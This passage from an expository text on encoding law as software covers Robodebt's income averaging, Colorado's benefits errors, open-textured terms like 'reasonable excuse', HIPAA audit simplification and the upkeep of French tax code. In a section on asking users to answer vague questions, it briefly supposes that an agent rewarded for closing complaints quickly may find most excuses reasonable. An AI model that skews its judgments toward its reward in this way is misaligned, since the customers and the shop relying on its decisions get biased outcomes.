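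The OECD also states that this code would not affect how anyone interprets the law. That is true formally but hard to believe in practice, because if every authority and bank runs the same code, the interpretation written into it becomes the working meaning of the law until somebody successfully challenges it in court.

Consistency can also hide errors. When two agencies encode a rule separately and treat the same family differently, the family has a reason to ask which agency is wrong. If the agencies share code, any mistake is the same in both and the family sees no discrepancy, just as a solver finds no difference between two encodings based on the same misreading. But a published version, unlike hidden, separate ones, gives critics a single text to examine, and one correction reaches everyone who uses it. Official code therefore looks like an improvement if people can challenge it and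 its owner has to respond, but dangerous otherwise.

Legislative drafters answer the critics differently, with Waddington's advice to encode a law while it is still a draft. The Jersey office helped build a free tool for this. The drafter rewrites a provision as an "if … then" statement, and the tool draws a map of its conditions. A policy officer marks each condition as met or not met, and the map shows whether the legal effect follows.

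If the shop had used such a tool on a draft of clause 1, a manager could have marked "defective" as met and "within 30 days" as not met, seen the result and objected. Someone entitled to make the choice would then have made it while the text was still easy to change.

Hildebrandt's keynote, published by COHUBICOL, gives an example from the GDPR. One article treats reusing personal data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collection. Another lists five factors for judging whether a new use is compatible, including the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences. The regulation doesn't make clear whether research must also pass the five-factor test. A programmer could give priority to either article or combine them, as the EU's data protection bodies seemed to prefer in 2022. Hildebrandt thinks the ambiguity was probably unintended but can't be sure,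 because legislation is often a compromise. If the negotiators had been required to settle every such point, there might have been no GDPR.

A drafter can meet part of this objection by leaving the choice of reading open in the code and labelling it as undecided. That is enough for a tool that helps people read the law, but software that has to make or refuse a payment needs an answer even where the politicians agreed not to settle the question. The objection has less force for the shop, where one company writes the whole policy, but the finance and marketing departments may each have approved clause 1 because each read it in its own way.

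### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of an agency automating its own reading of a law at scale. Although it wasn't a rules-as-code project, as de Koker notes, it shows that software can apply an agency's reading to hundreds of thousands of people before a court has considered it.

The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid social security benefits. The rate of the benefits concerned depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The department had people's own fortnightly reports, and it also had income data from the tax office, which covered longer periods. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system spread the tax-office figure evenly across the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. The two ways of finding someone's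 income look like this:

```
WHAT THE LAW ASKED FOR
  income of x in fortnight f = what x earned or received in f

WHAT THE SYSTEM CALCULATED
  income of x in fortnight f = total income in x's tax data
                               ÷ number of fortnights it covers
```

A hypothetical claimant earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. The claimant truthfully reports no income while on benefits. The tax data show A$13,000 for the year, an average of A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The system therefore assigns A$500 to each of the 13 fortnights when the claimant earned nothing, and calculates A$6,500 of apparently undeclared income.

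The two calculations give the same result for someone with a steady wage, so a test on such people would have shown no errors. But many people on benefits do casual or intermittent work. The court thought it should have been obvious to senior officials and ministers that averaging would often be wrong for these workers.

The system then asked the person to explain the discrepancy, which sometimes required payslips from years earlier. If they didn't provide enough information, it treated the averaged figure as correct and raised a debt. The government collected the money by reducing later benefits, taking tax refunds and recovering funds from bank accounts. The default for a missing fact made little difference in the example of the mug with a dog on it, but here it decided whether people owed money to the state.

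The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the later Royal Commission on the warnings officials received before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that legislation would be needed. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging, and stated that the government would not change how it assessed income and would not need new legislation. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

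People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal won numerous rulings that rejected averaging as the basis for a debt. These rulings changed the outcome only in their own cases, and the scheme kept using averaging for everyone else.

In November 2019, the minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts from averaging alone. About a week later, the Federal Court found that a debt raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful, as The Canberra Times reported in *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. In the class action that followed, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging alone. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

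The 2021 judgment included a declaration that reads almost like an encoding. A debt decision was invalid if all of the following held:

- the rate of benefit depended on fortnightly income;
- the government assumed that the person had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported;
- it relied only on tax-office data for that assumption, without evidence of a constant wage or any other support;
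- it reached the assumption by averaging.

The Federal Court declared decisions invalid *if* these conditions hold, but left open whether averaging is acceptable when there is evidence of a steady wage. An encoder who turned that *if* into *only if* would repeat the mistake that Kowalski described.

The first settlement, also in 2021, paid about A$112 million on top of refunds. A Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of new documents, which some members of the class action used to seek more. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, with the rest for legal and administrative costs. It extends to people who suffered psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt contributed. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reported about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government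 of more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had hoped for. According to Services Australia's page for claimants, *New robodebt class action settlement*, individually assessed payments will start only in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme stopped.

How much officials knew is less certain. In 2021 Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. In 2026, with the Royal Commission's documents available, Justice Beach saw a case that officials had deliberately or recklessly misused public office, and thought it was stronger for the period from 2017. The parties settled, so that case was not tested at trial.

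The agency was able to keep applying a reading that benefited it, and nobody who disagreed could make it stop until a case reached the Federal Court. On either account, the debts did not come from a programming error. As far as the judgments show, the software did what its designers wanted, and a perfect compiler would have produced the same debts. Unnoticed ambiguity was not the main problem either, since lawyers had raised the issue before the scheme began.

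The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) addressed this weakness in several of its 57 recommendations. It called for a clear path to review wherever government automates decisions, an explanation in plain language, and publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended that the department identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues and bring them to the attention of senior officials. That measure would have dealt directly with the problem that a person could win a case without the rule being changed.

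### Choices that nobody approved

People backed Robodebt's averaging rule, but Danielle Citron's 2008 article *Technological Due Process* describes an American system where wrong rules got in without anyone backing them. Colorado launched its Benefits Management System in 2004 to decide claims for Medicaid, food stamps and other assistance. Programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, and the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that the law didn't contain. Another cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law.

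Citron objects to the process as well as the errors. American agencies normally have to announce a rule change and let the public comment on it. In Colorado, the programmers had in effect made new policy without either step, and nobody realised there was a policy to comment on.

An encoded rule can also contain unnoticed choices that don't contradict the law. In *Rules, Computation and Politics* (2023), Denis Merigoux, Marie Alauzen and Lilya Slimani examined the programming of French housing benefits. A program that calculates a sum of money needs an exact instruction at every step, even where the legal texts give none. Whoever supplies the missing instruction may consider it a technical detail, but it can change how much a household receives.

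These cases call for different remedies. A list of every interpretation the programmers adopted, with a lawyer's name beside each, might have caught many of Colorado's 900 rules, because someone would have had to defend an asset limit that appears in no statute. Such a list would have done little about Australia's Robodebt, where the advice was already in writing but people outside the department had no effective way to get the rule changed.

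### The kettle in the sixth week

A shop needs both remedies, on a much smaller scale. Suppose a customer's kettle stops heating on day 41 and she asks for a refund, but the two encodings give different results.

The shop first has to name an owner for the policy, such as the head of customer service. Neither the programmer nor the firm that supplied the agent should be the owner, since neither answers to the shop's customers. The owner can choose between encodings A and B because the wording of clause 1 allows both, but that choice isn't legally final. Many countries give buyers of faulty goods rights that a shop can't remove, and many courts read an unclear consumer term in the customer's favour.

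The owner then writes the choice down:

```
READING 7
Clause:      1
Question:    Does the 30-day limit apply to defective goods?
Options:     A. Yes     B. No
Chosen:      B
Decided by:  Head of customer service, 3 March
Reasons:     The word order slightly favours A.
             Many faults only appear after weeks of use.
             Consumer law may require a refund anyway.
Test case:   Kettle fails on day 41. Refund.
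Open point:  B sets no time limit at all.
```

Recording the losing argument makes the entry more useful, because a new manager who notices the word order can see that somebody has already considered it. The open point shows the limit of the owner's power to interpret. Someone will eventually return a nine-year-old kettle, and the owner may be tempted to enter "B, but only for two years". Nothing in clause 1 supports a two-year limit, so adding one would be an amendment, and whoever controls the policy would have to rewrite the clause and publish it.

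The shop also needs a rule for conflicts between the policy and the checker. The obvious rule is that the published policy prevails, but the checker can't apply it because it runs only the code. The code therefore always prevails when the refund is decided, which was Diver's concern, so the rule has to specify what staff do afterwards. If the checker refused a refund that the policy allows, the shop pays it. If the checker allowed a refund that the policy doesn't, the shop doesn't ask for the money back. Otherwise, a customer who trusted the shop's answer could end up in Pintarich's position.

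Finally, the customer needs a way to object. Suppose the shop had begun with reading A, and the checker refused her refund. The message should give the reason in terms she can dispute: "We apply the 30-day limit to faulty goods as well." It should also put her in touch with a person, other than the owner, who can decide her case without waiting for a software change.

If she wins because her kettle was delivered later than the courier recorded, the matter ends there. If she wins because the reviewer thinks reading A is wrong, the owner must either change the entry or send the dispute to someone more senior. Until one of them settles it, the checker should refer similar requests to a person. The shop also has to find the customers it has already refused, which is easy if the checker stores the reading's number with every decision. A search for refusals under reading 7 might turn up seventeen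 other people with broken kettles, most of whom never complained, and the shop can write to them.

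## Handling terms such as "reasonable" and "good character"

The head of customer service could settle the dispute over the late kettle by choosing between two readings of clause 1. Clause 4 is harder because it lets the shop accept a late request from a customer who has "a reasonable excuse", and nobody can list in advance every excuse customers will give. If the policy's owner writes down that illness counts, it will still be unclear whether a sick dog does.

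Researchers have tried several ways of encoding terms such as "reasonable" and "good character". Methods that fix part of a term's meaning in advance save labour but get some cases wrong.

### Why rule-makers leave terms open

The standard account of open texture comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled cases and a disputed margin, which he called the penumbra. His example is a rule that bars vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but people can reasonably disagree about a bicycle or a child's electric toy car.

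Hart gave two reasons why drafters can't get rid of the margin. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't decided what they would want in the cases they didn't foresee. The people who wrote the park rule wanted peace and quiet but never considered how much of it they would give up for a child with a toy car. A longer definition would settle the question before anyone knew what was at stake. Hart therefore thought it could be better to leave a point open until a real case arises, even though people are then less sure what the rule requires.

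In some areas, cases vary so much that lawmakers choose an open standard from the start, such as "due care" or a "fair rate". "Reasonable excuse" is one such standard, so doubtful cases will be common under clause 4.

As Heydari and Leowald point out in *Closing the Loop* (2026), Hart accepted that fixed rules guide most of legal life without requiring a fresh judgement in each case.

*Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems* (Bench-Capon and Visser, 1997) reviews how legal software had dealt with such terms. Hart had concluded that deduction can't settle a case in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether a term applies. This is a problem for programs that work by deduction, and most builders limited theirs to easy cases. But somebody then has to decide which cases are easy, and Bench-Capon and Visser think that much of legal reasoning consists of resolving the hard ones.

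### Open texture, ambiguity and missing facts

A program can fail to answer a question for reasons that have nothing to do with open texture. American privacy law has good examples. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, encoded the parts of two statutes that control who may send personal information to whom. HIPAA covers medical records and GLBA covers financial ones. HIPAA raises all three problems:

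- **A missing fact.** A hospital may send a patient's records to a health care provider for treatment. If the hospital's database doesn't show whether the recipient is a provider, somebody can find out.
- **An ambiguity.** A hospital may send records to a public health authority to help control a disease. The encoders could not tell whether the authority must then use the records only for that purpose or may use them for any lawful purpose. Once someone with the authority to do so picks a reading, the question is settled for every later case.
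- **An open term.** If a patient is in a coma, a hospital can list them in its directory without first offering the chance to opt out. It must make the offer once this "becomes practicable". Suppose the patient wakes on Monday, confused, and recognises her son on Tuesday. Two doctors can know all of this and still disagree about when the offer became practicable.

A simple test is to imagine two careful people applying the term to a case with every fact available. If they agree, the only problem was a missing fact. If they disagree, but choosing one of a few readings would settle all similar cases, the text is ambiguous. If they would have to weigh the next case afresh however they decided this one, the term is open-textured.

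In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) borrows a similar distinction from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, between lacking information and having conflicting interpretations of the same information. More data helps only when information is lacking. A shop that asks a late customer for a hospital letter learns when the customer was ill, but it still has to decide whether the illness excuses the delay.

### Conditional answers and questions to the user

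Sergot and colleagues described a simple way to handle vague terms in the Nationality Act. The program assumes that the vague condition holds and includes it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." This preserves the Act's meaning and shows the reader which question remains. It works well for someone reading about their rights. But a refund tool can't pay a customer "if the excuse is reasonable", so somebody has to decide whether the excuse is reasonable before the tool pays.

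The program can also leave the question to its user. Bench-Capon and Visser observe that such a program then treats "showed good cause for late claim" in the same way as "aged over 65". Both are atoms that the user marks true or false, so nothing inside the program is vague. But the user still has to interpret the term, and two users may answer the same question differently. Each clerk in a benefits office could apply a different standard, while every printed explanation looked like a strict deduction from the statute.

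An expert will usually answer more consistently than a member of the public, but costs more. A stake in the result can also bias the answer. Applicants asked whether they are of good character will mostly say yes, and an agent that a shop rewards for closing complaints quickly may find most excuses reasonable.

### Replacing the term with a number

The shop could stop asking about excuses and accept any request that arrives within 14 days of the deadline. Every customer would get the same treatment, could check the result and wouldn't have to wait for staff. But the shop would then pay customers who forgot and refuse someone who spent two months in hospital. The law students who replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line made a similar trade-off. A fixed number also settles future cases before anyone has seen them, which was Hart's worry about long definitions.

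A formula can take more than one fact into account. Bench-Capon and Visser describe a model of Dutch unemployment law, which uses the concept of "suitable employment". Courts had applied the concept for many years, and J. H. de Wildt analysed their decisions statistically to produce a weighted formula. In general form, the term applies when

$$w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \cdots + w_n f_n > T$$

Each $f$ is a factor in the case, each $w$ is its weight, estimated from past decisions, and $T$ is the threshold. For clause 4, the factors might be the number of days late, days in hospital and earlier late returns. Other researchers used regression or neural networks to learn a formula from decided cases.

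These statistical systems always return a single answer, sometimes with a measure of confidence, but their arithmetic hides the conflict between reasons. A customer who asks why the shop refused her would learn only that her total was 0.46 and she needed 0.5. The method also needs many past decisions. Bench-Capon and Visser warn that a neural network with too many inputs for the number of cases is likely to give strange results, so a shop that has decided sixty late requests shouldn't try to learn twenty weights from them.

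### Reasoning from past decisions

Past decisions can also supply rules of thumb. If supervisors have always excused customers who were in hospital when the time limit ran out, the programmer can write that as a rule. Sergot and colleagues suggested combining such rules with conditional answers, but left them out of their program to keep it simple.

The program's behavior when no rule of thumb applies matters as much as the rules themselves. Under negation as failure, any excuse missing from the list would count as unreasonable. Uri Schild's 1989 thesis treated such rules as partial definitions, so if a case meets none of them, the program has only failed to establish an excuse. The code can be identical in both systems because they differ in how they interpret a failure.

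Schild later added rules for when a term does *not* apply. The program can then return yes for clear cases, no for clear non-cases and no answer for those in between. This matches Hart's picture well, but it doesn't remove all the vagueness. If the rule excuses anyone who was "seriously ill", somebody still has to decide what counts as serious.

Rules of thumb can also conflict. A customer may have been in hospital when the time limit ran out but have returned nine earlier orders late. Some systems show both arguments and leave the choice to the user, while others apply a general principle, such as preferring the more specific rule. Jaap Hage's reason-based logic records which reasons outweigh which. It allows several weak reasons together to outweigh a strong one, and people can argue about the ranking itself.

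Case-based systems work from the decisions directly. The best known is HYPO, which Kevin Ashley described in 1990 and which generates arguments about trade secret disputes. It compares cases along dimensions, such as how many outsiders were told the secret, and each dimension has a direction that favours one side. If a company won although it had told ten outsiders its secret, a company that told only three has a stronger claim on that point. HYPO ranks past cases by how closely they match the new one, without reducing the match to a score. A lawyer can follow this reasoning, but someone first has to read the cases and choose the dimensions.

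Bench-Capon and Visser conclude that the choice between rules, cases and statistics has received too much attention. They think it matters more whether a system handles hard cases and, if it does, how it settles conflicts between reasons. A system that doesn't allow for such conflicts can't help with borderline cases. An adviser can stay silent on those cases, but judges have to deliver a judgment even when the law has a gap, as Linna and Linna note in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025). Unlike a judge, a refund checker can pass the case to someone else.

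The philosopher John Horty has a more precise account of how precedent limits later decisions, which Heydari and Leowald explain with the park rule. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle. It reasoned that the moped's motor and dangerous speed outweigh its recreational use. That ranking of reasons constrains the next court in different ways:

- A motorised scooter that is just as fast must count as a vehicle.
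- A child's tricycle must not, because the only reason present is recreation.
- An ambulance raises a reason that no court has weighed, its emergency use. The court may decide either way, and its decision adds to the ranking.

On this account, the margin shrinks as decisions accumulate, and a program can apply the settled part. But higher courts sometimes overturn a ranking. In Horty's own example, an American appeals court held that a dredge wasn't a "vessel", relying on its earlier ruling about a construction platform. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2005. A program built on the earlier ruling would have given the wrong answer about similar dredges without flagging any uncertainty.

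### Checking the mechanical part and returning the rest

DeYoung and colleagues tried to leave the open terms alone and encode everything around them. They counted 84 clauses in HIPAA about sending information and 15 in GLBA. Most of the HIPAA clauses permit a disclosure under some condition, a few restrict disclosures, and the rest are exceptions. A disclosure is lawful if at least one permitting clause $P$ allows it and it satisfies every restricting clause $N$:

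$$\text{lawful} = (P_1 \lor \cdots \lor P_m) \land (N_1 \land \cdots \land N_n)$$

One permitting clause lets a hospital alert the police to a suspicious death. In simplified form, the encoding is:

```
a hospital may send information about x to y
  if y is acting as a law enforcement official
  and x has died
  and the information is protected health information
  and the purpose is to report the death
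  and the hospital believes that a crime may have caused the death
```

A staff or patient database can show whether the first two conditions are met. The last two depend on somebody's purpose and belief, so the encoders left them as atoms for a person to judge true or false. They couldn't drop the belief condition, because the rule would then let the hospital send the police the records of anyone who had died.

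Nearly every clause contained something that a computer couldn't check from existing records. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two ways to reduce the work. A bank's lawyers can approve one standard privacy notice, so that nobody has to check each copy sent to a customer. A hospital can also give its information desk access only to directory information, which guarantees that the desk discloses nothing else. With such measures in place, they estimated how much human checking each clause would still need per disclosure:

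| Human checking per disclosure | HIPAA clauses | GLBA clauses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 8 |
| A little, by a trained non-expert | 30 | 4 |
| A lot, by a medical or legal expert | 37 | 3 |
| Total | 84 | 15 |

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, counted 881 atoms in the HIPAA encoding, of which 578 were "subjective", meaning that a person had to judge them. They estimated that modest changes, such as standard message formats, would let a computer settle 402 of these, leaving 176, or 20% of all the atoms. So most of the "subjective" atoms weren't open-textured in Hart's sense. Many were questions such as whether a free-text message contained someone's medical history, which the sender could answer by filling in a field.

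After those changes, a computer could settle every atom in 17 of the 84 clauses and at least 80% of the atoms in another 24. It could settle none in six clauses, five of which consisted of a single subjective atom. These shares are a poor guide to the daily workload because they count each clause once, however often it applies. Garg and colleagues had no real data on how often each clause applies.

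Their main contribution is a procedure called *reduce*, which checks as much of a policy as the records allow and returns the rest as a shorter formula. It marks each atom as true, false or unknown and then simplifies:

- "True and Q" becomes Q.
- "False and Q" becomes false, so nobody needs to answer Q.
- "True or Q" becomes true, so again nobody needs to answer Q.
- "False or Q" becomes Q.

Their example is a rule that the records department must answer a patient's request for her own information at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3. An audit shortly afterwards returns one outstanding duty, which is that somebody in the department must send Alice her record by day 33. On day 11, Bob from the department sends her a message. The next audit confirms the sender, the recipient and the date, and leaves three questions for a person:

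1. Does Bob's message contain Alice's medical record?
2. Was it infeasible to reply on day 3?
3. Was it infeasible to reply on day 7, the only other day in between on which the log records anything?

If the auditor answers yes to all three, Bob's reply met the rule. If not, a later reply could still meet it by day 33, if the auditor answers yes to the same questions about that reply. Garg and colleagues proved that the shorter formula always gives the same result as the original policy, however much information is later added to the log. They also proved that the formula contains only atoms that can't be decided from the log. The conference version, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), reports that an implementation was fast enough for practical use on simulated logs.

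Auditors may still not have time to answer all the remaining questions. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, describe a second algorithm that advises auditors how often to check each type of subjective condition. It learns from earlier audits and weighs the audit budget against the losses from missed violations.

All of this work concerns audits after the event. DeYoung and colleagues recommend that a hospital's software assume the subjective conditions hold, let the doctor open the record, and leave the check until later. In an emergency, a delay could harm the patient. Refunds are rarely that urgent, so the shop can run the same simplification before it pays. If *reduce* returns a question, the shop holds the refund for a person to review, as it does when a blank field could change the answer.

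### Proving that an argument has the right structure

Heydari and Leowald think formal proof can be useful even when a legal argument involves open terms. They propose a system in which a language model writes the argument in a formal language based on Catala, and a small separate program checks it. For a filing deadline, the checker can prove that the date follows from the encoded rules. For an argument with open terms, it can prove that the argument covers every required step and that each conclusion follows from its premises. They hadn't yet compared the design with other legal AI systems.

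Heydari and Leowald use the example of the US Constitution's Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce between states and activities that substantially affect it. They divide the "substantially affects" test into five questions, including whether the activity is economic and whether its link to interstate commerce is too remote. The model has to answer each question with "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and give a written justification. The checker rejects an argument that skips a question, takes the questions out of order or gives inconsistent answers, but it can't judge whether growing marijuana at home is "economic".

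This guarantee is modest but useful. If a customer attaches a hospital letter to a late request, the shop's software could reject any decision that gives no reason or doesn't mention the letter. People under time pressure make both omissions.

Heydari and Leowald argue that precedent keeps settling open questions, in reply to the objection that open terms are so common in law that a checker could prove only trivial things. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld federal power over marijuana grown for personal medical use, so later courts don't have to decide afresh whether that activity is economic. The reply is fair for questions courts often see, but it depends on encoding the facts of each case in enough detail to show which precedent applies.

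More seriously, an argument can have the right structure and still be bad. Heydari and Leowald accept that five weak justifications in the right order would pass the check. The structure itself can also be disputed. Their checker enforces a rule that an argument fails if the activity isn't economic, whatever the other four answers are. But in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court said it did not need to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of non-economic activity, so the checker could reject an argument that a court would be willing to hear. Someone with interpretive authority has to approve the list of steps, as they would any other reading.

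Li rejects the whole approach for open-ended norms. The difficulty, Li argues, lies in the task and not in current models, because people have to settle among themselves what a word such as "fairness" requires. Li also argues that writing the answer down as a formula would destroy the practical knowledge that the task needs. The argument seems too strong as a claim about what software can do, since a program might predict a supervisor's decisions on excuses very well. It is more convincing as a claim about authority, because predicting a decision doesn't give the program the right to make it. For refunds, though, a shop can grant the program that right.

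### Six late customers

Clause 4 of the shop's policy shows how much the choice of technique matters. The shop might encode "reasonable excuse" in one of three ways:

- **Threshold.** Accept any request made by day 44, which is 14 days after the limit.
- **Rules of thumb.** Use two rules based on past decisions and refer everything else to a supervisor.
- **Human judgement.** Check every other condition by machine and refer the excuse to a supervisor.

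The rules of thumb are:

```
x has a reasonable excuse
  if x was in hospital on day 30
  and x asked within 14 days of leaving

x has no reasonable excuse
  if the only reason x gives is forgetting

if neither result follows, ask a supervisor
```

All six customers below bought standard, non-defective goods for less than $200. The goods are unused except in the last case. In the table, clause 4 lifts only the time limit. This is an interpretation, so the owner should record it.

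| Customer | Threshold | Rules of thumb | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot, and asked on day 33 | Accept | Refuse | Refer |
| In hospital from day 20 to day 70, and asked on day 75 | Refuse | Accept | Refer |
| Was nursing a dying parent, and asked on day 41 | Accept | Refer | Refer |
| A flood cut off the village for a month, and the customer asked on day 60 | Refuse | Refer | Refer |
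| Spent the night of day 30 in hospital, left the next morning, and asked on day 45 | Refuse | Accept | Refer |
| In hospital from day 25 to day 38, asked on day 40, but had worn the coat | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Applying the threshold takes no staff time, but the customer who forgot gets paid while the one who spent fifty days in hospital is refused. The customer with the dying parent gets a sensible result only because she happened to ask before day 44.

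The rules of thumb handle the long hospital stay correctly and send the supervisor only two cases. They also accept the request from the customer who spent one night in hospital and then waited two weeks. A supervisor might well have refused it, since the customer had 29 days before the hospital stay to return the goods. The rule's author was probably thinking of long stays.

Human judgement keeps the whole of clause 4's meaning, including the discretion in the word "may". The other two techniques lose that discretion whenever they accept a request automatically. Partial checking keeps the supervisor's task small. The request to refund the worn coat never reaches the supervisor, because no excuse could make the coat refundable. For the customer who spent fifty days in hospital, the software has already checked the goods and the amount, so the supervisor only decides whether the excuse is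 reasonable and whether to accept the request.

For a shop with few late requests, the simplest choice is to refer them all to a supervisor. A busier shop could begin that way and have supervisors record their reasons as well as their decisions. It could then write a rule of thumb once supervisors had decided a good number of cases for the same reason. The reasons matter because several different rules would fit the same list of accepted hospital patients. If the supervisors had written "couldn't get to a post office for most of the month", the programmer would have had a better rule than "in hospital on day 30", and the request from the customer who stayed one night would have gone to a supervisor.

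## Testing encoded rules and updating them when the law changes

One of the shop's rules of thumb for clause 4 excuses a customer who "was in hospital on day 30". The 30 comes from the time limit in clause 1. If the shop lengthens that limit, somebody has to remember to update the 30 in this rule too, because the program will not flag it.

With four clauses, a careful programmer can find every such number in an afternoon, but statutes are harder. Sergot and colleagues found that once their encoding of the Nationality Act had hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy was "largely a matter of luck". They began building special editors and a dictionary of the conditions in use. Their changes came from reading further into the same Act, not from amendments by Parliament, so their experience probably understates the work of keeping an encoding current for years.

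### Matching the layout of the text

The Imperial team wrote their program to resemble the Act, partly to make it easier to maintain as the law changed. Other researchers made this a design principle called structural correspondence, in which each part of the encoding matches one identifiable part of the source text. The literature usually calls it isomorphism.

Routen and Bench-Capon (1991), in *Hierarchical formalizations*, argue for it with an example from British pensions. One section gives a pension to people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948. Another defines pensionable age as 65 for men and 60 for women. Here are three ways to encode the rule for men:

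```
VERSION 1:  x gets the pension
              if x is a man over 95

VERSION 2:  x gets the pension
              if x is a man born before 5 July 1883

VERSION 3:  x gets the pension
              if x was over pensionable age on 5 July 1948

            x is over pensionable age on date d
              if x is a man
              and x is over 65 on date d
```

Version 1 is what an expert might have told a programmer in August 1978. It would have been wrong within a year, because by then some men over 95 had been too young in 1948. Version 2 stays correct until Parliament changes the pensionable age, but nothing then marks the line as out of date. In version 3, the programmer edits the definition, and the change applies to every rule that relies on it. A lawyer can also check version 3 one section at a time, without working out dates of birth.

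The shop's "day 30" has the same fault as version 2. The programmer should have written "the last day of the time limit" and left the number in clause 1.

Structural correspondence is harder to achieve when one provision is about another. Section 79(1) of the Housing Act 1985 defines a secure tenancy, which gives a tenant extra rights. Section 79(2) makes subsection (1) subject to exceptions in a schedule and in several other sections. It mentions no houses or tenants, only other provisions. An encoder can deal with it in at least three ways:

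- **Copy every exception into the rule for section 79(1).** The result may be correct, but it draws on many parts of the Act, and an amendment to any of them means editing one very long rule.
- **Give each group of exceptions its own rule.** The main rule then checks that "the exceptions in schedule 1" don't apply. The Imperial team did this for section 11(2) of the Nationality Act. One critic, Gordon, objected that a program should model the law and leave out the statute's section numbers. Routen and Bench-Capon think it's often an attractive compromise.
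- **Write section 79(2) as a rule about other rules.** This keeps the Act's own layout, and Routen and Bench-Capon defend it at length. But the encoding can then no longer run as a simple logic program.

Some provisions apply another provision as of a different time. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko found an example in section 121 of the US tax code, on profits from selling a home. A surviving spouse who sells within two years of the death can keep up to $500,000 of the profit tax-free if the couple met the conditions of an earlier paragraph just before the death. The program must therefore be able to apply the earlier paragraph as of a past date. If Congress edits that paragraph, the result for surviving spouses changes too, even though the paragraph about them stays the same.

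Structural correspondence shows a programmer which piece of code to edit first, but not how far the effects of the edit will spread. The Imperial team matched their rules closely to the Act, but they still had to revise every rule that mentioned parents because of a section about legitimacy.

### Keeping old rules for old cases

Many updates only replace a number. The French family benefits that Merigoux and colleagues encoded depend on a coefficient that the government revises each year to track inflation. A programmer can keep such numbers in a table, each with its start date, and add a row for each update. Other updates change the structure of the calculation. The benefits had no income cap until a 2015 reform reduced them for wealthier households, and adding a row to an existing table could not have expressed that change.

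An agency can't delete the old rules when the law changes, because a family that appeals in 2016 against a decision about 2014 needs the 2014 rules. One solution is to keep a complete copy of the program for each year. This suits an annual tax, but it's awkward for a case that begins under one year's rules and ends under the next. The alternative is a single program in which each rule has its own dates of effect. That handles cases that span a change, but the program grows with every amendment and becomes harder to read.

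Most projects also use version control, software that records every edit and can restore any earlier state of the code. Catala's user guide covers it in a chapter on real projects, along with monitoring changes in the law and running tests automatically. The record of a change needs the date from which the rule applies as well as the date of the edit, because the two can differ. Suppose a programmer edits an amount on 15 January. If lawmakers raised the amount from 1 January, December's decisions were right and should stand. But if a court ruled that the agency had been misreading the law, December's decisions were wrong, and the agency may have to redo them with the new code.

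### Thirty years of French income tax

The program that calculates French income tax is an example of encoded law that an agency has had to keep current for decades. The tax authority, the DGFiP, works from a tax code of roughly 3,500 pages and writes the rules in M, a language designed for the purpose in 1990. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) reports about 90,000 lines of M, which the authority's own compiler turned into 535,000 lines of C, a general-purpose programming language.

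M was too limited for some calculations that involved returns from different years. The authority no longer had anyone who could extend the language, so in 1995 it wrote the missing logic in C. Staff updated the M rules and the C code every year, and the C code grew to 35,000 lines as they added special cases. The authority eventually published most of the M rules but kept the C code private for fear that somebody would find security holes, so outsiders couldn't reproduce anyone's tax calculation.

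They also couldn't easily tell which law a line of M implemented. An article on Catala in *1024*, the bulletin of the Société informatique de France (2022), shows an expression from the published code and concludes that only the person who wrote it could know which article of law it represents. If the code doesn't follow the structure of the law, whoever updates it after an amendment must first find the old rule.

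Even M's arithmetic was obscure. If a taxpayer leaves a box blank, M gives it a special undefined value. Adding 5 to a blank gives 5, but multiplying a blank by 5 gives another blank. Programmers wrote "+ 0" after a variable to turn a possible blank into a zero. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko needed more than a year to work out such behaviour. They began by entering invented households into the public tax simulator and comparing the results with their own. Later the tax authority let them read its compiler's source code in its offices, on condition that they took no information away.

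Their replacement, Mlang, is a new compiler for the existing M rules. They designed a small companion language, M++, to replace the handwritten C. In their 2020 paper, they reported that the DGFiP had formally approved the change, and they expected all French tax returns to go through Mlang within a few years. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) described the transition as still under way in June 2022. The compiler's GitHub page has instructions for downloading the M rules that the authority has released, so anyone with the technical skill can build and run them.

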